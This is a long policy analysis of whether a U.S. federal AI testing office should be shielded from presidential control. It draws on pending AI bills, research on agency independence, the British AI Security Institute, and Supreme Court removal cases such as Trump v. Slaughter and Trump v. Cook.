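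According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan was rewriting the bill by then and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would let states keep stricter AI laws, expand incident reporting, and require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human help. She released a summary on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither account mentions any change to how the under secretary would be appointed.

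AI legislation was most likely to pass before the end of the year as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that lawmakers were trying to add export controls on AI chips to the bill. They did not report any attempt to add a testing body, and there is no sign that one had been added.

Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire with this Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

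A veto is a real possibility for any bill that protects the head from the president. In March, the White House published a legislative framework that explicitly opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI in general (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). It left room for existing agencies, which may be one reason Obernolte's bills stay inside the Commerce Department. A Democratic House could pass a bolder bill, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

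The proposal most open to change is probably the SAFE AI Act, whose full name includes "Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations." Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of it on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes outside checks on developers' work and emergency powers against dangerous models, but it does not name the official who would use those powers. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

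## Should a testing body be independent of the president?

There is a good case for preventing the president from influencing a testing body's results. The case is weaker for its spending and priorities, and weaker still for any orders it gives to companies. Congress can treat these matters separately, because an agency's independence consists of several legal features, and Congress can grant some without the others.

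### Seven features of independence

Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed the statutes of federal agencies for seven features that can limit a president's control. The last column of the table applies their list to an office that only tests and reports.

| Feature | What it means | Use to a testing office |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | A superior may dismiss the head only for stated reasons | Makes it safer to refuse to change a finding |
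| Specified tenure | The head serves a set number of years | Could carry a head past an election |
| Multimember structure | Several members share control | Leaves no single person to pressure, but slows decisions |
| Partisan balance | The law limits how many members one party may hold | Only possible with a board |
| Litigation authority | The agency's own lawyers can represent it in court | Small, unless the office can compel access to models |
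| Budget and congressional communication authority | The agency can send budgets, comments and proposals to Congress without White House clearance | Lets the head tell Congress about findings and about pressure |
| Adjudication authority | The agency decides individual cases, much as a court does | Small, unless the office grants licenses |

No feature appears in every agency that people call independent. Datla and Revesz cite an earlier survey of 32 such agencies, only 17 of which had an explicit rule against dismissing their leaders without cause. They conclude that agencies lie on a spectrum and that a president may deal with an agency in any way that Congress has not validly forbidden. On that view, a bill would have to spell out each feature of independence its sponsors wanted.

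An agency can also have some of these features without others. Congress created the first of these agencies, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate railroads. Its members had six-year terms and for-cause protection, but the commission was originally part of the Interior Department. No one mentioned "independence" in the debates over its structure. Congress mainly wanted expert and impartial decisions, which is also what most people want from a testing office.

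### The case for independence

The main argument for independence is credibility. Outsiders can't repeat many of CAISI's tests, because the questions are secret or the model is not yet public, so they have to trust the office. That is difficult when the president can fire its head and has a stake in the result. Even if CAISI correctly reports that a Chinese model is behind its American rivals, a foreign government can dismiss the report as propaganda. An independent head would make the finding more credible, and so more useful to the administration that wanted it.

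Independence could also help a head resist short-term pressure. A president benefits immediately from a popular product launch or a rising stock market, while the harm from a hidden danger may appear only under a successor. A company that fails to persuade the testers can also apply pressure through the president's staff, who usually know less about the subject. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) argues that close White House control of environmental rules can sideline an agency's expertise.

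A third argument is continuity. Representative Obernolte told a House hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law but wanted the office to focus on standards. A law could therefore keep the office open while its testing work shrank. Continuity is a good reason to pass a statute that names testing as a duty, but it has little bearing on whether the president should be able to dismiss the head.

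The weakest of the four arguments is that developers might share more secrets with an office that the White House could not turn against them. Anthropic's dispute with the administration gives developers some reason to fear this. Google asked in 2025 for "secure data-sharing" as part of any work with the government on national security risks, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. But five developers have signed testing agreements with an office that has no independence. A legal ban on passing their information to other agencies would address the fear more directly than a rule about dismissing the office's head.

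Foreign partner governments probably care more about who will see their secrets than about the director's job security, though there is little direct evidence either way. The British institute tested o1 jointly with its American counterpart while Kelly, a former White House aide, led the American institute.

### The case for presidential control

The classic defense of presidential control is Elena Kagan's 2001 article *Presidential Administration*. Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, had worked on domestic policy in the Clinton White House. She argues first that presidential control makes agencies more accountable, because voters can see a president more easily than a bureaucracy and so know whom to blame. The president also has a national constituency and therefore some reason to consider the general public. If the president doesn't control an agency, civil servants, interest groups and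 congressional committees compete to do so, and all of them have a weaker connection to the national electorate.

Her second argument is that a president can make government more effective by coordinating agencies whose work overlaps, comparing risks that each agency sees only in part, and pushing a slow bureaucracy to act. This applies well to AI testing, because several agencies share that work.

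Kagan also argues that a statute giving a decision to an executive branch official should usually be read as letting the president direct that decision. The conventional view at the time was the opposite, and she notes that no court had settled the matter. On her reading, even if the AI Security and Innovation Act became law, the president could order CAISI's director to withhold an evaluation unless Congress expressly forbade such orders.

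However, she prefers open presidential control to hidden control, because a president who acts in secret is freer to favor narrow interests. She praises Clinton for issuing public directives and criticizes the Reagan administration for trying to conceal its influence. By that standard, the White House has handled CAISI badly, because the public learned from unnamed sources about the instruction to stop publishing and the request for informal reports.

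Kagan also makes an exception for science. She sees no good reason for a president "to displace or ignore purely scientific determinations," though she wants a strong presidential role when officials must decide how much risk to accept. Whether a model solved 45 percent of a set of cyber tasks is a scientific question, but whether that makes it too dangerous to release is political. Choosing which hazards to test and wording a summary are harder to classify because they mix technical and political judgments. She takes some comfort in the fact that presidents seldom know or care enough to interfere in technical work, but that has not been true of AI testing in 2026.

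The unitary-executive position holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so everyone who uses that power must answer to the president. The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on James Madison's idea of a chain in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. On this view, if Congress breaks the chain, voters can no longer tell who is responsible for a bad decision.

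The majority also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise. It said that freedom from the president often results only in an "increased subservience to congressional direction." Kagan joined the dissent. That is consistent with her article, in which she defends presidential control as good policy but accepts that Congress has broad power to limit it.

The accountability argument is powerful when an official can license a company or ban a model, because that official governs people who never voted for them. It is much weaker when the official only tests models and reports the results. If the head reports that a model is dangerous, the president can still decide to do nothing, and voters can judge that decision better if they have seen the report. An elected government still has a fair claim to set the office's priorities, because the office spends public money.

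A practical objection to independence is that a testing office can't do its job alone. The Commerce Department's 2025 plan put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations and expected it to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Those agencies, which answer to the president, hold the most sensitive knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they could shut out an independent director they distrusted. Congress could give the director a seat at interagency meetings, as Obernolte's bill would, but the important conversations might happen elsewhere.

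A director whom the president trusts would probably learn more and have more influence. But a director can keep that trust by avoiding bad news.

### Would an independent body drift toward the industry?

An agency outside the president's control may fall under the influence of the companies it oversees, a problem known as capture. Datla and Revesz recount that by the 1960s it was clear that independent agencies suffered from capture just as other agencies did. Critics said that the railroads had captured the Interstate Commerce Commission, even though its members were protected from dismissal. Some reformers proposed more presidential control as a solution.

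A testing body would be unusually exposed to this danger because it needs developers' models, it recruits from the same small group of specialists, and its staff may want to work for a developer later. No president can dismiss the leaders of private evaluation firms, but those firms still depend on AI companies, which can limit their access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out.

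Presidential control does not reliably protect a testing body from industry influence. In 2025 the Trump administration made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact." *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) contrasts this with the mission of CAISI's predecessor, which included working with academia and civil society as well. A president who wants the industry to grow quickly may push a testing body closer to the companies it tests.

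Congress can also reduce capture in ways that don't depend on whether the president can dismiss the head. Datla and Revesz note that the legal scholar Rachel Barkow recommends considering an agency's source of funds, the qualifications for its leaders, and requirements that it consult others.

### Evidence from federal programs

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007), which has the best data on political control, compares federal programs run by political appointees with programs run by career civil servants. It measures performance by the scores from 0 to 100 that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to 614 programs. Agencies and budget examiners answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program, and results made up half of the score. Lewis found the type of appointment for 242 of the officials in charge.

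| | Career managers | Senate-confirmed appointees | Other political appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of managers | 25% | 62% | 11% |
| Average score | 69.6 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Average time in post | 38 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Had worked in the same bureau before | 71% | 25% | 37% |

Appointees may have had harder programs to run, so Lewis controlled for the type and size of each program, the structure of the bureau, and the politics at the time the program began. Programs under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower, a modest gap that is roughly the distance between the 90th and the 95th percentile. The gap was no longer statistically clear when he replaced the scores with the budget office's broad grades, such as "effective" and "adequate."

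Programs whose heads served for a fixed term scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. But only 7 percent of the programs, or roughly 40, had such a head, and Congress does not assign fixed terms at random. Programs run by the chair of a commission showed no clear advantage, though there were even fewer of them. If anything, this supports the idea that the features of independence have separate effects.

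Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the work to 1,016 programs and compared different kinds of appointees. Programs run by people from the president's campaign or party performed worse than those run by other appointees or career managers. Gallo and Lewis acknowledge in their abstract, which appears in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential Patronage Makes for Bad Managers* (2013), that such appointments arguably improve accountability.

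These findings apply only partly to CAISI. The scores measured how well a program was managed, not whether its head told the truth under pressure, so a program could score well and still withhold an unwelcome result. Lewis also advises caution in applying his results to smaller and less well-known agencies, for which he often lacked data. Career managers are also not necessarily independent, since most work under political appointees.

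The study does support choosing a head with experience. Familiarity with the bureau and longer tenure were both associated with better scores, while appointees' higher education and private-sector management experience were not. CAISI's last two permanent directors came from outside and served a combined 92 days. But the office is so new that few people could have spent years there, and a director from outside may know much more about frontier models.

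Economic forecasting is probably closer to CAISI's work, because a forecast is a technical judgment that others can later check. Lewis summarizes several studies of it. Among American states, the most accurate forecasts came from offices that mixed the two kinds of control, with either a political appointee leading career staff or a career director leading staff who had no job protection. Federal agencies of different designs did not differ in the accuracy of their current-year forecasts. The White House budget office was more optimistic than the Social Security Administration in some longer-range forecasts, but its optimism did not vary with the number of political appointees. These studies suggest that protecting the staff may do as much for accuracy as protecting the head.

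### Evidence from central banks

Economists have studied independence most closely in central banks, where politicians may want low interest rates before an election even if inflation follows. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared 72 countries. They scored each bank's legal independence and counted how often its governor changed, reasoning that a government that replaces governors frequently probably controls them.

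Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but countries that changed central bank governors frequently tended to have higher inflation. A strong statute evidently has little effect where governments ignore it or find ways around it.

By this measure, CAISI looks highly dependent. Three heads left in under three years, whereas a central bank governor who serves a normal term stays for several years. But turnover is an imperfect measure, because heads can leave for other reasons, as Kelly may have done. Turnover can also be a result of inflation rather than a cause. Dreher and colleagues (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, studied 137 countries and found that high inflation itself made a governor's departure more likely. Once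 they allowed for this, turnover no longer clearly predicted inflation.

A central bank is only loosely comparable to a testing office. Both face politicians who want good news now and may leave the problems to somebody else. But a central bank controls interest rates and usually earns its own income, and the public can see the inflation rate every month. CAISI has no comparable power, depends on Congress for money, and may hold the only copy of its test results.

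### The British AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, and the institute has published evaluations since 2024. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no founding statute. Ministers renamed it in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security," without needing a vote in Parliament. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press comparison with CAISI's budget.

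The prime minister and the technology secretary chose the first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, without a confirmation vote. A director, who is a civil servant, runs the institute day to day. British law generally requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after open competition, and ministers do not normally hire or dismiss them personally. The director therefore has some practical protection from ministers, but it comes from rules that cover the whole civil service.

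The institute's publications are useful but selective. In May 2024 it reported tests of five leading models without naming them. Later that year it published its results on o1 but withheld the biology findings. It continued publishing after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024.

Britain's experience shows that a testing body can publish without legal independence. It is weaker evidence that the United States could do the same with a director whom the president can dismiss at will. The British institute has more money and a more secure director than its American counterpart. It also faces less commercial pressure, because most of the companies whose models it tests are American. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception. British ministers have also had good reason to want the work published, because it gives their country influence over a technology built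 mostly elsewhere. The institute has no founding statute to prevent a future minister from stopping publication.

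## Can Congress protect the head from dismissal?

Congress probably can't protect the head from dismissal if the head runs a separate agency with power over AI developers. It has a better chance if the head works under the commerce secretary and only tests models and reports the results. No federal AI testing body has had a for-cause rule, so any forecast about one has to be inferred from cases about other officials, including trade regulators, a central banker and a postmaster.

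### From Myers to Collins

The Constitution provides for impeachment but otherwise does not mention dismissal. The Supreme Court has filled the gap mainly by interpreting the clause that gives "the executive Power" to the president.

*Myers v. United States* (1926) began when President Wilson fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. The Court struck down the requirement. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, went further than the case demanded and wrote that a president must be able to remove anyone for whom he can no longer be responsible.

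Nine years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. The Court unanimously upheld the commission's for-cause rule. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress by investigating and by filling in the details of laws, helped the courts by deciding cases, and so exercised "no part of the executive power." That description understated the executive role of an agency that could bring charges against companies, but Congress relied on the decision to create dozens of agencies with protected leaders.

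*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor whom a special court appointed to investigate senior officials. The attorney general could dismiss the counsel only for good cause. Although prosecution is plainly executive work, the Court upheld that rule by seven votes to one because it decided that the rule did not keep the president from doing his job.

The Court then narrowed these exceptions in three cases. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), it rejected a double layer of protection, in which officials with for-cause protection could dismiss a board's members only for cause. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it rejected protection for an agency's single director. According to the Congressional Research Service, two exceptions remained, one for expert commissions without substantial executive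 power and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied *Seila Law* to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Defenders of the director's protection argued that the agency had less power than the consumer bureau and did not regulate ordinary people directly. The Court replied that the president's removal power matters even when an agency affects the public only indirectly. That reasoning makes it harder to argue that the head of a testing office can be protected because the office's reports affect developers mainly through what other people do after reading them.

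### What the Court decided in Slaughter

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the exception for expert commissions on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic FTC commissioner in March 2025. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held that he needed no such reason because the FTC's for-cause rule violates the separation of powers.

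Chief Justice Roberts relied on history as well as the unitary-executive argument about accountability. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the first departments, and it chose wording that implied the president already had that power. If the power comes from the Constitution, Congress can't reduce it by statute.

The Court said the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules that bind companies, investigates and decides cases against them, and sues them in federal court. Roberts also gave a shorter test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties." This test matters most for an AI body because voluntary testing is arguably not "against" anyone.

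Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that the Congress of 1789 settled only whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, not whether a law could limit the president's reasons for one. She pointed out that Congress had passed for-cause rules for commissions since 1887, and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. The historical evidence is more evenly balanced than the six-to-three vote suggests, but a bill drafted now has to satisfy the majority.

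Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the ruling's effect. Congress gave many agencies broad power to make rules and judge disputes when it thought their leaders would be independent, and the president now controls that power. Gorsuch wants courts to be stricter about vague grants of authority. Courts could therefore strike down a law that let an AI body block any model it considered "unsafe" without defining the word, even if the president could fire the head at will.

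The majority declined to define the limits of executive power and said that not every office Congress creates has any. It left open the status of the Federal Reserve and of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. Justice Thomas refused to join this part, but five justices did, so it is still part of the Court's opinion. The Court also did not decide whether Congress may protect inferior officers from dismissal.

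### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continued. He had tried to remove her in August 2025 over what he said might be false statements on mortgage agreements.

Most of the decision was about what the statute means. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court held that "cause" must imply that a governor is unfit for the post, and that a president's wish for a more congenial colleague is not enough. Cook was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling about her chance to answer the charges.

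But the Court also addressed the Constitution, in reply to Justice Thomas's dissent. It reasoned that the country's founders feared political manipulation of money and kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free of full presidential control. The Federal Reserve continues that tradition, the Court said, so Congress may protect its governors from dismissal.

An AI testing body could make a similar policy argument, because suspicion of political interference damages trust in test results much as it damages trust in a currency. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy. The majority gave no very satisfying answer beyond history, and an AI body has no comparable history.

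The closest early American counterpart to a body that tests AI systems is probably the Mint Board. Under a 1792 law, it checked each year that the country's coins contained the right amount of gold and silver. Most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss. The chief justice also served on it, and Sotomayor cited his role as evidence that early officials could have some independence. Roberts replied that the president could have removed the chief justice from the board, though not from the Court. He evidently regarded even this testing work as service in the executive branch.

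The votes are not encouraging either. Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases. If the other seven voted the same way again, an AI body would need both of them to accept that AI testing resembles central banking.

*Cook* is more useful as a guide to drafting. If Congress writes a for-cause rule, it can define cause as unfitness or misconduct, require written notice of the evidence, and give the head a set time to reply. It should also tell courts to hear any challenge quickly, because a director whom the president fired during a month-long evaluation would need a court order within days. Cook kept her seat for ten months of litigation because a district court ordered it. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case.

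### Three imaginary statutes

Suppose Congress passed one of three laws. The first would create an office that tests models by agreement with developers and publishes reports. The second would also let the office require a developer to hand over a model. The third would let it license models or halt their release. The table gives an estimate of whether a for-cause rule would survive under each law. All six entries are inferences from the cases, and the last column assumes that the head is an inferior officer.

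| Power of the office | Head answers directly to the president | Commerce secretary appoints and supervises the head |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by agreement and reports | More likely to fail than survive | Probably survives in the lower courts, less certain in the Supreme Court |
| Can compel access to models | Probably fails | Uncertain |
| Licenses models or halts releases | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails |

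### Is measurement executive power?

An independent head of the voluntary office would have to argue that measuring something is not an exercise of executive power. The best support is in *Slaughter*. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," a phrase from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), and accepted that such powers may serve only to help Congress legislate. He also wrote that an agency without any executive power need not follow the rule of presidential removal. That exception is all that remains of *Humphrey's Executor*. An office that tests a model with the developer's permission gives no orders and punishes nobody. The Constitution also lists setting the standard of weights and measures among the powers of Congress.

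This argument is respectable but has several weaknesses. *Buckley* was about who could appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, not who could remove them. The Court let members chosen by Congress gather information because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. CAISI's findings go mainly to developers and executive agencies, so the office is hard to describe as an assistant to Congress. A law could make the office report to Congress first, but that would raise the question of why it was not part of Congress.

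CAISI's place inside a department is a further difficulty. The exception in *Humphrey's Executor* was for an agency with "no place in the executive department," and CAISI's parent, NIST, has belonged to one department or another since its founding in 1901. Roberts's three examples of bodies without executive power were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists, and Georgetown University. All three have charters from Congress, but none is a government office. A testing body outside every department would fit the exception better, but it would lose the daily contact with other agencies that CAISI depends on.

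Roberts also described investigative powers elsewhere in the opinion as "quintessentially executive." The two passages may be consistent, because investigating whether a company has broken the law is a step toward punishment, unlike measuring what its product can do. But a judge who wanted to rule against the office could easily quote the passage on investigative powers, just as a sympathetic judge could quote the first.

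Sotomayor named the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies likely to lose their independence, though it cannot set safety standards or impose fines. It mainly investigates accidents and makes recommendations. Her prediction is weak evidence, because dissenting justices often describe a ruling as broadly as they can. Still, CAISI's work is more like the board's than the FTC's.

The exception covers only agencies with no executive power at all. Besides running tests, a testing office signs agreements for the government, spends public money, handles classified information and works with foreign institutes. These activities may not count as executive power, since a national museum does most of them too. But foreign relations are close to the center of the president's job, so the joint tests with Britain might be stronger evidence of executive power than the tests of American companies.

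The office's position would also change if a different law attached consequences to its findings. If Congress banned federal agencies from buying any model that failed CAISI's cyber test, the staff would run the same test as before, but a company whose model failed would lose its government customers. The safer design is to have the commerce secretary or another official read the report and then decide separately whether agencies may buy the model.

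A single director would also face *Seila Law* and *Collins*, which both rejected protection for agencies with one head. A board might help slightly, but not enough to justify having one for that reason alone. A for-cause rule for an independent head would probably fail even if the office only tested and reported. The rule would have its best chance in a body that sits outside any department, has no power to compel anyone, and sends its work mainly to Congress.

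### Compelled access and licensing

The power to compel access makes the case for protecting the head from dismissal much weaker. Ordering a developer to hand over a valuable secret model or be fined is an action against a private party. Some developers will refuse, and then someone has to impose the fine or go to court. The majority in *Slaughter* treated both as executive power. The office could reply that it was only collecting information and that congressional committees can issue subpoenas too, but that doesn't address enforcement.

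Congress could divide the work so that the director requests access and the commerce secretary issues the order and sues if necessary. The director's job would then be much like the one in the voluntary office, and the for-cause rule would be about as likely to survive in court as it is there. However, a secretary could decline to issue an order against a company the president liked. Congress could give the secretary ten days to either issue each order or publish a reason for refusing, which would at least make the refusal public.

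Congress almost certainly could not protect the head of a body that licensed models or halted releases. Such a body would write rules, apply them to particular companies and punish violations, which is very nearly what the FTC does. Roberts wrote that the FTC's own rule limiting dismissal was "not a close case." Giving the body five members from both parties would not help, because the FTC had that structure too.

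The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act is in much the same position, since that official would write binding rules and license the organizations that audit developers. A for-cause rule for the post would probably not survive in court. The bill's sponsors would do better to write precise standards for granting and revoking licenses, which would also meet Gorsuch's objection to vague delegations.

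### A head who works for the commerce secretary

The law is more favorable to protecting the head from dismissal if the head is an inferior officer whom the commerce secretary appoints. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the secretary of the navy had discharged a young naval engineer in peacetime, contrary to a statute. The Court ruled for the engineer, holding that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, Congress may also limit the department head's power to dismiss that officer.

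*Slaughter* did not overrule *Perkins* or *Morrison*, and lower courts generally have to follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Supreme Court itself abandons it, even when later decisions have weakened it. A district judge would therefore have good reason to uphold a for-cause rule for the director in the AI Security and Innovation Act. The secretary would appoint the director, who would have no regulatory power and only one layer of protection from dismissal, because the president can dismiss the secretary at will. Gorsuch described the Court's holding as a rule about "principal officers," so a different rule could apply to officers below them.

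The Supreme Court might not be so accommodating. Madison's chain includes the lowest officials, so Roberts's reasoning does not obviously stop at department heads. At oral argument, the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic of his position extended to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some language in the opinion was "exceptionally broad" and that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. *Morrison* looks especially vulnerable because it relied partly on *Humphrey's Executor*. *A President Unbound*, a California Law Review article, quotes the passage that shows this reliance and argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled more than the one case it named.

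*Perkins* is the stronger precedent for a testing office because it is older and does not depend on *Humphrey's Executor*. But it concerned an engineer with no authority over policy, and *Seila Law* described the exception as covering only officers with limited duties. The director of CAISI runs an office and chooses what it tests. A cautious drafter would leave the choice of tests to the secretary, but political pressure is hardest to detect in the choice of hazards. The clause most likely to survive in court would therefore give the director the least protection in the decisions that most need it.

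An inferior officer must have a superior who supervises the officer's work. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that patent judges in the Commerce Department had too much power for inferior officers because no superior could review their final decisions. It gave the head of the patent office authority to review those decisions. If Congress barred the secretary from changing CAISI's findings, the president's lawyers could argue that the director had become a principal officer. The argument would be weaker than in *Arthrex* because a test report does not bind anyone, and Congress could weaken it further by leaving the secretary in charge of the office's budget, staffing and general priorities.

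The other conflict concerns Senate confirmation. Myers was also an inferior officer, but the president had appointed him with the Senate's consent. Taft distinguished *Perkins* on that ground, reasoning that Congress may limit dismissal when it has given the appointment to a department head. *Perkins* could therefore fail to support a for-cause rule in a bill that required the president to nominate CAISI's director and the Senate to confirm the nominee. Sponsors will probably have to choose between Senate confirmation and a for-cause rule.

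A for-cause rule that binds the secretary may also fail to bind the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* raises the question of whether a president can directly dismiss an inferior officer appointed by a department head. If the White House did push out Collin Burns over the heads of his superiors, as the Washington Post's sources said, the problem is not just theoretical. A bill could let only the secretary dismiss the director, but a court might strike down that restriction first.

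Even if the restriction held, the president could tell the secretary to find a cause, and could fire a secretary who refused. President Nixon did something like this in 1973 to get rid of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss Cox, but the next official in line fired him despite his protection from dismissal. The firing did Nixon great political damage, but a fight over the director of a small testing office would attract far less attention.

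Congress could instead try to make the head an ordinary career employee. Officials count as officers only if they exercise significant legal authority, and someone who only tests models and writes reports may not. The civil service laws give most career employees considerable protection from dismissal. But those laws exclude policymaking positions, and Gorsuch pointed out that a regulation issued in 2026 applied the exclusion to tens of thousands more posts. A statute would have to explicitly exempt CAISI's head from that category. The post would also lose some standing. Sotomayor warned, too, that the majority's reasoning could eventually reach the civil service.

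### If a court strikes down the rule

Courts usually strike down an invalid for-cause rule and leave the rest of the statute in force, a practice called severability. The Supreme Court did this in *Free Enterprise Fund*. In *Seila Law*, seven justices agreed that the consumer bureau could continue with a director the president could dismiss at will. Judges ask whether Congress would have preferred no agency to one with a head the president can dismiss at will, and they rarely conclude that it would.

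If Congress protected the head from dismissal and a court struck down that protection, the office itself would probably survive. That is mostly good news for a testing office, but it could be the worst outcome for a licensing body. Congress might grant strong powers only because it expected an independent head, and then find that it had given those powers to the president. Justice Gorsuch noted that taking them back would probably require enough votes to override a veto.

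*Slaughter* did not decide what happens to the rest of the FTC's statute or whether the commission's past actions are still valid. Paul, Weiss expects companies to use the ruling to challenge decisions against them, and some may argue that an agency must lose its broadest powers along with its independence. A developer that failed to get a license could bring a similar challenge against an AI regulator. It would have much less to challenge in a voluntary test report, which has no legal force. A court would probably review a for-cause rule for a purely voluntary office only if somebody dismissed the director.

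Congress does not have to leave the outcome to judges, because it can include a fallback clause in the original law. For a director who works under the commerce secretary, it could use words like these:

> If a final judgment holds the limit on removal invalid, the Director shall serve at the pleasure of the Secretary. The rest of this Act shall remain in force, including its requirements for testing and publication. The judgment shall not affect the validity of any earlier evaluation or report.

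The reference to a final judgment prevents an early ruling by one district judge from changing the director's status while an appeal is pending. The fallback could also add safeguards that do not depend on tenure, such as a duty to tell Congress the reasons for a dismissal.

Another kind of fallback would take away a power and keep the protection. Sotomayor asked why the Court could not remove the FTC's objectionable powers and keep the for-cause rule, if the agency had acquired too much power. *Arthrex* provides some precedent for this, since the Court changed what the patent judges could do instead of abolishing their jobs. A law on compelled access could provide that if the director's power to issue orders makes the for-cause rule invalid, that power passes to the secretary and the rule stays. The clause quoted above would then apply only if a court still rejected the protection. This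 kind of fallback would not work for a licensing body, which would have little left to do without its licensing power.

The opposite approach, a clause that closes the whole office if a court strikes down the for-cause rule, would be a mistake. It would show how much Congress cared about independence, but a president who wanted no testing could then fire the director, win the lawsuit and shut the office down.

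## Should the Senate confirm the head, and who should be eligible?

Senate confirmation is probably worth the delay for an official who writes binding rules or licenses auditors, but not for a director who only tests models and reports the results. Confirmation lets the public examine candidates before they take office, but it does little to keep them in the job and can leave the post without a permanent head for months. Eligibility rules matter at least as much, because many of the people best able to test frontier models have earned salaries and shares from the companies that make them.

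### When the Constitution requires a Senate vote

Congress can always require confirmation, but it can let the commerce secretary appoint the head alone only if the head is an inferior officer. The main test comes from *Edmond v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld the transportation secretary's appointment of civilian judges to a Coast Guard appeals court. The Court defined inferior officers as those whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. The judges reviewed serious criminal sentences, but a superior could take them off that work without cause, and another court within the executive branch could reverse them. Justice Souter agreed with the result but warned that having a superior may not be enough to make an officer inferior.

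In *United States v. Arthrex, Inc* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the test to more than 200 patent judges. The head of the patent office set their pay, decided which cases to open and chose who would hear them, but could not reverse their decisions. The government argued that he could still get the result he wanted by adding friendly judges to a panel. The Court replied that this was the problem, because the public would not know whom to blame. Justice Thomas pointed out in his dissent that the Court had never before rejected Congress's choice to let a department head appoint an officer.

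The Court limited its ruling to adjudication, meaning decisions in individual cases. Duffy and Mascott note the odd result in *Executive Decisions After Arthrex* (2021) that a confirmed official must be able to review some of these decisions but need not have that power over, for example, a decision to prosecute someone.

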